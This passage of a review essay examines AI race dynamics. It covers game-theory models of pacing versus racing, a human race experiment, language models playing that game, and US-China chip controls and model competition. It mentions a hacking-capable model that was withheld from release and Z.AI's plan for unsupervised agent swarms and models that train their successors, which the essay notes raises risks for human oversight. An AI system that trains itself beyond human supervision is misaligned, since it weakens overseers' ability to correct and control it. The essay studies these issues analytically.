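In the middle region, the same two firms facing the same danger could settle into either pacing or racing. Suppose the hazard is 0.9 and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Measured against a firm's current profits, pacing together from a level start is worth 0.40 and racing together about 0.345, so both firms would prefer to pace. But in a worked example where one firm is slightly ahead, a leader that slows down while its rival always races gets 0.340, a little less than it would get by racing. This is Jervis's stag hunt again, but here it follows from the firms' profits instead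 of being assumed.

Under the paper's assumptions, firms can't sustain pacing when the hazard is below the lower cutoff. Even a threat to race forever if a rival breaks the pace works only if both firms prefer pacing together to racing together, and below the cutoff they prefer to race.

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about a disaster only as a loss of profit. In the racing-only region, they would keep going even if a hazard tolerable to shareholders were intolerable to everyone else. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that took wider losses into account would find pacing easier to sustain. The model also assumes that both firms know the hazard. In reality, one company might believe the hazard is 0.9 while its competitor believes it is 0.3, and the competitor would then race.

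Faster safety research makes a given level of capability less dangerous. It also lets firms that pace move faster, so they give up less by not racing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example, the cutoffs drop to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are also more willing to pace, at least if the hazard grows during a race.

In the pacing equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh construct, the leader slows or stops so that the follower can catch up, and the two move together only after it has. Most real proposals are different. Amodei, for example, wants the United States to pace while keeping its lead. The model doesn't prove that such a plan would fail, but it doesn't support the idea that a follower would agree to stay behind. If capability is already far ahead of safety, the leader would lose and risk so much by waiting that it prefers to race forever.

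Information plays nearly the opposite role here to its role in *Racing to the Precipice*. Suppose each firm learns about its rival's models only when they are released, some time after they are built. A firm could then race in secret while pretending to pace, and gain a lasting lead before its rival could respond. This wouldn't be worth the danger when the hazard is high, but when it is moderate, firms will keep pacing only if the delay is short enough.

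How soon firms must see each other's progress for pacing to hold depends on the danger. With the same α, β and *g*, the formula gives a maximum delay of about 0.61 units of the model's time at a constant hazard of 0.9, and about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6. The units are arbitrary, but the ratio means that at the lower hazard, where firms are only slightly better off pacing, they need to see each other's progress about seven times sooner. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests frontier models.

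The two models conflict less than they seem to. Developers have a reason to cut corners when they learn that the race is close. But if they can also learn when a rival breaks a promise, they can respond, which gives the rival a reason to keep it. A published capability test usually provides both kinds of information, so it is much more likely to help if the companies already have an agreement that the results can help enforce.

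### How much of the speed comes from the contest

A company might hurry because it wants its profits sooner, because other people will bear most of the harm, or because it wants to beat a rival. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these motives. In the main scenario, three AI companies ("labs") go through a "takeoff" period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering of AI models and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on making models more capable. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A catastrophe at any lab wipes out the value of all three. If there is no catastrophe, labs that finish the takeoff earlier have a better chance of winning a large commercial prize.

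| Scenario | Compute spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

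Progress continues even at tiny shares because Gan assumes that the labs' total compute doubles every six months and that better AI speeds up research.

The large gap between the race and the common rule comes from how each lab judges a month of delay. Discounting makes income worth 0.25 percent less for each month it is delayed. An industry with a common rule would therefore accept another month whenever it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 0.25 percentage points. A lab acting alone needs a reduction of 0.75 points, because it counts only a third of the hazard it creates and the other two labs bear the rest. A month's delay also gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize, which raises the required reduction by another 7.5 points. A racing lab therefore slows down only if a month of delay lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points.

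In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 12 percent if arriving early no longer helped a lab win the prize. That is 63 of the 69 percentage points that a common rule would remove, or about 91 percent. But the contest's share depends on which change comes first. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard it creates and leaves the contest in place, the chance falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39 percent of the 69 points. The contest and the uncounted hazard multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the reduction between them. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average is 44 percent.

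These percentages depend on assumptions, not measurements of real companies. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Gan then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability, which partly builds in a large role for the contest. The calculation does show that if delay were this valuable, impatience and shared harm alone couldn't explain such a fast race.

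A lab that doubted the danger would need much less competitive pressure to move fast. Gan reports that once the chance of catastrophe at full speed falls below about 12 percent, no level of competition reproduces the assumed speed. By his formula, this is because labs would then devote at least half their compute to capability even if speed won them nothing. So people who think the risk is that low can explain the pace of AI without competition. In the model, delay is valuable only because safety research accumulates over time. If it didn't, neither the racing labs nor an industry with a common rule would slow down.

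The common rule comes close to a moratorium on capability research, and the labs would be better off under it even if they cared about no one outside the industry. Their combined payoff, leaving out what they earn from customers along the way, is the chance of avoiding catastrophe multiplied by the discounted value of finishing. This is about 0.24 of the full value when they race and 0.79 under the common rule. But each lab would gain by breaking the rule while the others kept it, so a voluntary pledge would not hold.

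In Richardson's equations, a rival always responds to restraint with some restraint of its own. Gan finds that when one lab slows down slightly, the others' response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs. With two labs, the rival also slows down. With three, the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each lab would have without it, and with four, more than eight times. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. Gan's main scenario has three labs and a prize worth exactly three times as much, so a small slowdown by one lab has no effect on the others, though a large one slows them somewhat.

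Rules that require more safety work reduce risk much less if they don't also cover speed. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety share rises from 5 to 25 percent of compute, racing labs stop serving customers and use that compute to go faster. The chance of catastrophe falls only to about 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if the labs also follow a common rule on speed. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan concludes from the model that the accord won't slow the race. But the model assumes labs lose nothing by dropping customers, so it probably exaggerates how readily they would do so.

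Adding labs increases the danger in nearly all of these calculations. Gan notes that a May 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn reached a related conclusion, that dividing a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts the resources towards speed. Armstrong and colleagues found an exception when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, adding teams makes it less likely that the winner is a weak team taking risks.

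Gan also finds that if every lab published all its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish with a delay and keep some research private, and even an open-weight model doesn't reveal everything its developer learned while making it. The analysis leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without slowing down themselves.

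### A race game with real people

All these models assume that developers calculate well and respond to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival companies.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Two Safe players earned 1 point each for the round, and two Unsafe players earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round, so the expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split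 the prize.

The winner also risked a setback that would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

Consider first a version of the game with only two strategies, always Safe and always Unsafe. If *p* is the maximum risk, a player can expect the following over nine rounds:

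| | Rival always Safe | Rival always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always Unsafe | 121.6 × (1 − *p*) | 68 × (1 − *p*) |

Two Safe players tie, so each gets half of the 100-point prize plus nine points, for a total of 59. When a Safe player faces an Unsafe one, the Safe player loses the race and earns only 0.6 points in each of nine rounds, for a total of 5.4. The Unsafe player wins the whole prize and earns 2.4 points per round, for a total of 121.6 if no setback occurs.

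Mutual safety is an equilibrium if 59 ≥ 121.6 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* is at least about 0.515. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium if 68 × (1 − *p*) ≥ 5.4, which means *p* is at most about 0.921. Only mutual unsafe play is stable below 0.515, both outcomes are stable between 0.515 and 0.921, and only mutual safety is stable above 0.921.

The game also changes as the maximum risk, *p*, rises. When *p* is below about 0.13, both players are better off if both are Unsafe, so there is no dilemma. From there to 0.515, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. From 0.515 to 0.921, it is a stag hunt, in which each player's best choice depends on what they expect the rival to do. At a maximum risk of 60 percent, a player choosing between the two strategies should play Safe only if they are at least 68 percent sure that the rival will too. At 90 percent, they need to be only about 3 percent sure.

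Going from 60 to 90 percent made almost no difference, although it should have made an enormous one. After the first round, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time in the 60 percent group and 56.4 percent of the time in the 90 percent group. This was Fernández Domingos and Han's main preregistered comparison. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured with a choice among gambles, also didn't predict how they played, though the researchers had expected it to.

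The group with a maximum risk of 10 percent was added later and chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. Its difference from the 60 percent group is small to moderate, about a third of a standard deviation. But the two groups took part months apart, and their makeup was quite different. South Africans made up 69 percent of the lower-risk group and 23 percent of the higher-risk group. The difference in choices is no longer statistically clear in regressions that adjust for nationality and allow for paired players affecting each other.

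Part of the explanation may be that real players had more than two strategies. Someone who plays Unsafe once and Safe for the rest of the game beats a player who is always Safe by half a step. Over nine rounds with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has only a 10 percent chance of a setback and can expect 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allow strategies that copy the rival's last move, always playing Safe is not an equilibrium in any of the three groups. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, the only equilibrium is to start Safe and then copy the rival. But their analysis predicts that players will open with Unsafe at 60 percent and Safe at 90, so it doesn't explain why the two groups showed no difference.

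### Does falling behind make people reckless?

After the main predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. In a regression that controlled for the player's own last move and position in the race, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The type of analysis they had preregistered allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057).

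The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe rose by about a third for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant if the analysis accounts for the player's first move (*p* = 0.048) and not significant otherwise (*p* = 0.113). When a player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the pattern reversed, and players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experiment doesn't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development, though it is a reasonable hypothesis to test in another one.

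The experiment also can't show how people would have played without a rival, because every participant had one. The unsafe option earned more points in every round, whatever the rival did, so some participants may have chosen it for the points rather than to win the race.

### Language models in the same game

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared the human participants with seven language models, most of them small and cheap, playing the same game. In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average at 54 percent, and the three Google models ranged from 73 to 83 percent.

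People and models differed more in their patterns of play than in their averages. Pham and colleagues used an algorithm to group similar games and found eleven common patterns. About 13 percent of the games, including roughly half of GPT-5.4-nano's, fitted none of them. People used all eleven patterns, while every game by Claude Opus 5 fell into two, both of which began with both players choosing Safe. The best predictor of a player's moves also varied. For people and Claude Sonnet 5 it was the rival's last move, for GPT-5-nano it was the gap in the race, and for two of the Google models it was the level of risk.

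In races with three to five players and no special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, a pattern that resembles a fear of falling behind. When Pham and colleagues added one sentence telling it to act as an executive with a high tolerance for risk, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 63 percent of the time when leading and 50 percent when last.

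Models like these may also understand the game poorly. Pham and colleagues tested an eighth model, the small open-weight Qwen2.5-7B, on the rules. It recalled them correctly 97 percent of the time but could work out the current state of a race only 37 percent of the time, and the expected payoff 17 percent. The seven models in the main comparison may do better, but language models are for now a poor substitute for human participants in this kind of research. The results are even weaker evidence of how AI systems would behave if a company let them help decide how fast to develop the next model.

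### What a £2 prize can show

In the experiment, only a winner could suffer a setback, which limits how well the results apply to governments and companies. A player who was worried about the risk could avoid it by losing, but an AI catastrophe of the kind in the formal models would hit the cautious loser as well. The experiment is closer to the case of a company that ruins itself by releasing a faulty product. The small stakes are another limitation, though they may be a less serious one. Larger stakes could make people more careful or more desperate to win, and it is hard to say which.

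Decisions in companies and governments also pass through many people, including engineers who can object and lawyers who worry about liability. Rivals can talk to each other, sign agreements and watch each other for years. The participants were anonymous strangers who could do none of these things and finished in about 20 minutes. They chose Unsafe more than half the time, but because of these differences, that is almost no evidence of how often an AI company would.

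The failed prediction may be more useful. Players saw their current risk on the screen in every round, yet they were no more cautious when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rise in the hazard moves firms from racing to pacing. Real developers have no such number to look at and disagree widely about what it would be. If they respond as weakly to the size of the risk as these players did, a growing danger might not produce the restraint the model predicts.

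Low-stakes games are better suited to comparing rules than to predicting how reckless people will be. Researchers could run the same race with and without a rival, make a disaster ruin both players, or let pairs promise to keep choosing Safe. They could also vary how many rounds pass before each player sees the other's moves, to test directly whether secrecy makes players less cautious.

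## Are the United States and China reacting to each other?

The order of events is weak evidence that the United States and China are reacting to each other, because governments act for several reasons at once and rarely rank them. If China builds something after the United States does, it may have planned to all along. The evidence is stronger when an official or a document gives the other country as the reason for a step, and stronger still when the step would make little sense otherwise.

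By that standard, the two governments are plainly reacting to each other over chips. There is less evidence that either country develops better models because the other does, although the case became stronger in 2026.

### From China's AI plan to the chip controls

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world-leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan describes AI as a new focus of international competition and refers to the strategies of other major countries. The Obama administration had published a US strategy nine months earlier. The planners evidently had foreign progress in mind, but they also wanted economic growth and better public services. China had been writing long-term technology plans for decades and would probably have written one for AI in any case.

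The American reaction to the plan is better documented. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired. In its final report of March 2021, the commission cited China's ambition to become the world's AI leader within a decade. It urged the government to stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

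In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, on 7 October, the Commerce Department issued the first controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment. The department said it was concerned that China would use the chips to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. A year later it added less powerful chips and more equipment to the controls. It also extended licence requirements to 43 countries, because Chinese buyers were getting round the first version.

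China was trying to make its own chips long before the US export controls. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and made chips a priority of its "Made in China 2025" plan the following year. But Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy inferior domestic chips until the controls restricted their access to Nvidia's. Domestic chips have since taken a large share of the Chinese market from Nvidia.

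By May 2025 the US government was reacting to those chips in turn. The Commerce Department announced that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, then softened this to a warning about the risks. Global Times' *China urges US to correct Huawei chip curbs* (2025) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry's response: "Tripping others won't make you run faster". This is a clear case of action-reaction, since American controls had created much of the demand for Huawei's chips before American officials tried to limit their use.

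### DeepSeek and "Winning the Race"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in one day, and Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. In July his administration published "Winning the Race".

Trump ordered the plan on 23 January, before the panic over R1, although it looks like a response to R1. Some of the largest American spending commitments also came before the panic. Microsoft announced $80 billion for its financial year on 3 January, OpenAI and its partners announced a $500 billion data-centre project on 21 January, and Meta announced up to $65 billion on 24 January.

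R1 probably influenced the plan's contents. The plan encourages American companies to publish open-weight models, the kind that had just made DeepSeek famous, and tells the government to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. Liu and Widder found that R1 also gave officials a new argument for restrictions and spending that many of them already wanted.

DeepSeek's R1 model is also not evidence that the Chinese government was reacting to the United States. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for him than money. Xi Jinping invited him to a meeting of leading entrepreneurs in February 2025, after R1 became a sensation.

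### What happened when one side eased off

The spiral and deterrence models differ most in their predictions of how a rival responds to restraint. Neither country has slowed its AI development enough to test these predictions, but both have sometimes loosened restrictions.

In July 2025 the US government let Nvidia resume selling the H20, a weakened chip made for the Chinese market, after blocking its sale in April. By September, China's internet regulator had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China. The United States later approved sales of the stronger H200. ASPI's *Trump arrives in Beijing with US tech CEOs in tow* (2026) notes that the approval barred military use and capped volumes at half of what Nvidia sold to American customers. China pushed its companies towards domestic chips throughout this period.

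Even a government with no ambition to dominate would want its own supply after losing access to a foreign one, although a supporter of the deterrence model could say that China wanted independence whatever Washington did. The United States could also reverse each approval as easily as it had granted it, so the approvals did not give China a secure supply.

Trade restrictions fit the spiral model better, because the two countries have sometimes eased them together. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to any company at least half-owned by blacklisted firms. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, minerals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Trump and Xi then agreed a truce, under which the United States suspended its new rule for a year (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*) and China suspended its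 new controls. The truce held only in part. In June 2026 the Pentagon added Alibaba and the carmaker BYD to a list of companies it says support China's military, and Beijing put export controls on two American rare-earth companies.

When China withholds minerals, it is retaliating rather than racing, because this doesn't make Chinese models any better. But the retaliation shows that each government watches the other closely and can respond to restraint as well as pressure when the terms are clear.

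### Mythos and the Chinese response

The best evidence of a reaction to a model itself comes from the case of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but declined to release it publicly because it was so good at hacking. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), it had found flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that was 27 years old. It could also combine flaws into a working attack without an expert's help. Anthropic gave access to the US government and about 40 organisations.

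That month, at a meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese research institute asked Anthropic executives to give Beijing access too, and they refused. Exame's *China teria solicitado uso de modelo mais avançado da Anthropic* (2026), citing a New York Times report, says the request did not come from the Chinese government. The request still alarmed the National Security Council and strengthened some Trump advisers' belief that Beijing would do anything to catch up. A country would have made the same request whether it wanted to find its own software flaws before an attacker did or wanted a weapon.

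Chinese officials were just as suspicious. The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* cites anonymous people familiar with the officials' thinking, who said in August that the officials saw Mythos as a potential weapon and wondered why Anthropic would not let China use it for normal purposes. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, expressed the same worry publicly, naming Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article about dangers to Chinese infrastructure. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) notes that Chen did not claim that anyone had used either model against China.

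There is good evidence of alarm, but much weaker evidence that it led to a government push. A Wall Street Journal article carried by Mint (2026) reports that Beijing "pushed domestic companies to match the technology" but doesn't say which officials did so, when, or what they offered or threatened. The Business Times describes officials talking to Alibaba and other companies, but about how to limit the risks of the companies' own increasingly powerful models.

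Some companies acted without being pushed. In June the Chinese security company 360 released a bug-finding tool that it compared to Mythos. Its chief executive, Zhou Hongyi, said that such a powerful weapon "can't remain solely in American hands", according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. Zhou was making a Chinese version of the race argument, though he was also selling a product.

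The best-known claim came from Z.AI, also called Zhipu. On 14 August it announced GLM-5.3 and compared it with Mythos 5, the current version of Anthropic's model. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* gives the company's results, which nobody had independently verified:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming software flaws | 84.5% | 83.8% |
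| Turning known flaws into working attacks | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks finished in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| The same in six hours | 130 | 247 |

If the figures are right, Z.AI had caught up at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them, the skill that worried Beijing. Mint reports that Z.AI said it had matched Mythos, but these figures support only a narrower claim.

It is also unclear how much of GLM-5.3 was a response to Mythos. Z.AI had concentrated on coding since early 2025, more than a year before Mythos appeared, and a model that writes good software tends to be good at finding bugs. In a test by the American security company Semgrep, Z.AI's previous model, GLM-5.2, caught 39 percent of one common type of flaw, compared with 32 percent for Anthropic's Claude Code, as Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI company Z.ai targets Anthropic’s Claude Mythos* reports. Z.AI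 would probably have built a strong bug-finder without Mythos. But it launched GLM-5.3 as an open alternative to Mythos, and its founder, Tang Jie, had publicly promised to rival Anthropic's Fable 5, the version of Mythos with safeguards, by the end of the year.

### Z.AI's plan for self-improving AI

On 11 July, a month before that announcement, Tang sent his staff a letter about the next two years, which Wallstreetcn's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reproduces. He called the plan "Touch High" and told employees that anything short of the summit was failure. Z.AI would work on tasks lasting months or years, on large groups of AI agents that run without supervision, and on "fully self training", in which models would write their own code, produce their own training data and train their successors, so that progress no longer depended on the speed of human engineers.

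The letter is useful evidence because Tang explains his reasons at length, and most of them have nothing to do with the United States. He argues that high-quality human data is running out, that the real commercial opportunities come from more intelligent models, and that AGI should be able to make discoveries on the scale of relativity. But he also follows foreign rivals. He writes that companies overseas are planning clusters of one or two million chips, and suggests that the real purpose of these clusters is to let models train themselves. He also says that speed matters most in developing large models.

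Tang's letter contains no evidence that Mythos frightened Z.AI into racing. He doesn't name Mythos, but he refers to a leading overseas model, almost certainly Mythos, whose developer held back its full release because of the risks. He uses it to argue for safety, saying that research on controlling superintelligence has to advance together with superintelligence itself. He promises to spend on the scale of ten billion yuan, or about $1.4 billion, to understand how models make decisions.

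Another passage looks more like a reaction. Tang defends publishing Z.AI's models for anyone to download, writing that advanced AI should not be something that a few rules can take back at any time. He was probably alluding to events in June, when the US government ordered Anthropic to get licences before offering Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to foreigners, and the company temporarily switched both models off.

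He has kept to the plan since. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that in November he called self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it created new risks for human oversight.

### The rule of 16 November 2026

While Z.AI was planning to train models on this scale, Washington was preparing to restrict the compute available for such training. Chinese companies could not buy Nvidia's best chips, but they could rent them in other countries. American analysts had known this for years. In January 2025 Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services. The Institute for Progress later estimated that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from rented overseas data centres, and another 7 percent from smuggled chips.

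The new rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is low: The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts it at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* at about 330 of a more advanced kind. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also applies to chips a data centre already has, if it starts renting them to Chinese companies. Chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil now need licences as well.

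The Commerce Department tied the rule to Chinese behaviour, saying it wanted to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions. As for the timing, Rush Doshi, who handled China policy in the Biden White House, thinks the controversy over Jensen Huang drove the decision. Huang, the industry's most prominent opponent of chip controls, had resigned as head of Nvidia days earlier over an affair with a businesswoman. US authorities reportedly believe Chinese intelligence recruited her, a report China rejects. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, also blames American domestic politics, including rivalry between government departments.

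Doshi and Chen may both be right about why the rule came out in November. But the House of Representatives had passed a bill with the same aim in January, so the idea had broad support well before the scandal.

Beijing answered within a day. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States went ahead, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Both ministries said it broke an understanding between the two leaders. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit understanding in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while Chinese minerals kept flowing. American officials had been complaining that the minerals were arriving too slowly, so each government could say that the other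 had broken the deal first.

### Did the controls slow China down or spur it on?

The day after the announcement, Z.AI's shares fell 6.8 percent, while shares of SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, rose by as much as 9 percent. Investors expected the rule to hurt companies that train models and help companies that make chips. The record since 2022 suggests they were right about both.

Chinese developers describe compute as a serious constraint. At a Beijing conference in January 2026, reported in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026), Yao Shunyu of Tencent named chip production, especially the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, as one of the main bottlenecks. At the same event, Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much compute as China. China's diplomacy is consistent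 with this. Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council, says that in earlier talks the Chinese side focused on export controls while the American experts focused on safety. McGuire favours strict controls, but a government would be unlikely to spend so much effort on restrictions that did it no harm.

Those who think the controls backfired point to Huawei's growing sales and the efficiency of Chinese models. DeepSeek adapted its latest model to Huawei's chips. Yao said that Chinese teams can do better with very few chips once someone else has proved an approach. The efficiency argument is weaker, because Chinese companies publish many of their methods and American companies can use them with far more compute.

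The argument that US export controls spurred China's chip industry is harder to dismiss. Chinese chipmakers gained customers when the United States limited Nvidia's sales, but its limits on manufacturing equipment make those customers harder to supply. Restricting only the chips would probably have spurred the industry much more.

No one knows what China would have done without export controls, and the controls have always had large gaps. Epoch AI estimates that China lagged the United States by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, a period of chip renting, smuggling and changing rules. That lag could mean that the controls stopped China from catching up or that they made little difference. The lab leaders' accounts make the first explanation more likely. Slowing China for a few years is more likely to have been worth giving Huawei a captive market if AGI arrives soon.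 If AGI takes decades, the United States may have helped to create a competitor in the area where its lead was largest.

### Is the race a story?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the race for AI supremacy began largely as a story told in the West. He saw little evidence that China was racing to build AGI when Americans started to invoke that race, but he thought that acting on the story could make it come true.

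Much of the record up to 2025 supports him. The American commission treated China's goal of leading in AI by 2030 as a reason to hurry, but that goal concerned research, industry and government services and did not amount to a crash programme for superintelligence. Chinese regulators were also willing to slow their own companies. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, they delayed model releases by three to six months while they wrote rules on generative AI, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, interviewed in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. A government that thought a few months could decide its future would be unlikely to accept such a delay.

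The view that China is mainly pursuing adoption rests on similar evidence. In August 2025 the State Council set targets for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70 percent penetration by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It set no comparable target for AGI. Even Tang's letter partly supports this view, since he calls his bet on AGI "counterintuitive" because the rest of the industry is hurrying to make money.

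Statements from 2026 are harder to fit into this account. Chen Yixin called AI the main battleground of the rivalry with the United States. McGuire says that catching up in AI is Beijing's "number-one priority", though he is describing talks held under Biden. Z.AI, one of China's best-known AI companies, has announced a two-year push towards self-improving AI. This is a company's plan rather than a national programme, and Z.AI may not get the chips it needs, but American officials who worry about a Chinese attempt to build AGI can now cite it as an example.

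Some Chinese engineers have come to believe in the race too, which is the kind of effect Ó hÉigeartaigh warned about. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a September post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to take over his own speciality within a year. Liu says he keeps working on AI because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped, so he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race". He also compares Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. Many American supporters of racing say something similar about the Chinese Communist Party. The post is one man's opinion, but commenters overwhelmingly agreed with it.

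A third group of sceptics thinks the contest that matters is among American companies. The spending announcements of January 2025 support this view, since the companies made those plans when their only serious competitors were American. Chinese progress would then be partly a by-product of that contest. Yao said once American labs have shown that something works, Chinese teams can usually reproduce it within months. American advances can therefore speed up Chinese work even if nobody in China feels threatened. An American slowdown would then leave Chinese labs with less to copy, which is nearly the opposite of what the race argument assumes.

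### Which steps were reactions?

| Step | Evidence that the other country prompted it | Likely without the rivalry? |
|---|---|---|
| China's AI plan, 2017 | Some: cites foreign strategies | Yes, in some form |
| US commission's advice, 2021 | Strong: cites China's goal | Research funding yes, chip limits no |
| US chip controls, 2022 | Strong: directed at China's military | No |
| China's chip drive | Strong for its pace since 2022 | Yes, but more slowly |
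| DeepSeek's R1, 2025 | Weak | Yes |
| "Winning the Race", 2025 | Moderate for its contents, weak for its timing | An AI plan yes, this one no |
| Z.AI's GLM-5.3, 2026 | Moderate: built to be compared with Mythos | Probably, with less emphasis on hacking |
| Z.AI's self-improvement plan, 2026 | Weak to moderate: mentions foreign chip clusters | Probably |
| US rule on rented chips, 2026 | Strong: directed at Chinese workarounds | No |

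The steps with strong evidence of one country reacting to the other all concern chips, and most are attempts to hold the other side back or to escape being held back. Most of the models have commercial or scientific explanations that would hold without a foreign rival. In Richardson's terms, *k* is clearly above zero for chip policy, but there is too little public evidence to estimate its size for frontier models.

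Mythos could change that assessment. If Beijing did order or pay companies to match it, a single American model directly increased Chinese effort, with no new restriction involved. So far the claim rests on one sentence in one newspaper article. A procurement notice, a funding decision or a named official's account would make the claim much stronger.

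## Do AI companies slow down when a rival does?

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each publish a policy on the safety precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Both policies now depend partly on what competitors do.

In 2026 both companies also paused some of their work. Each cited its own accidents as the reason, and there is little sign that either paused because the other had.

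### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for dangerous capabilities such as hacking. A "High" model makes existing dangers considerably worse, and OpenAI promises not to release one without adequate safeguards. A "Critical" model creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards even while OpenAI is still developing it.

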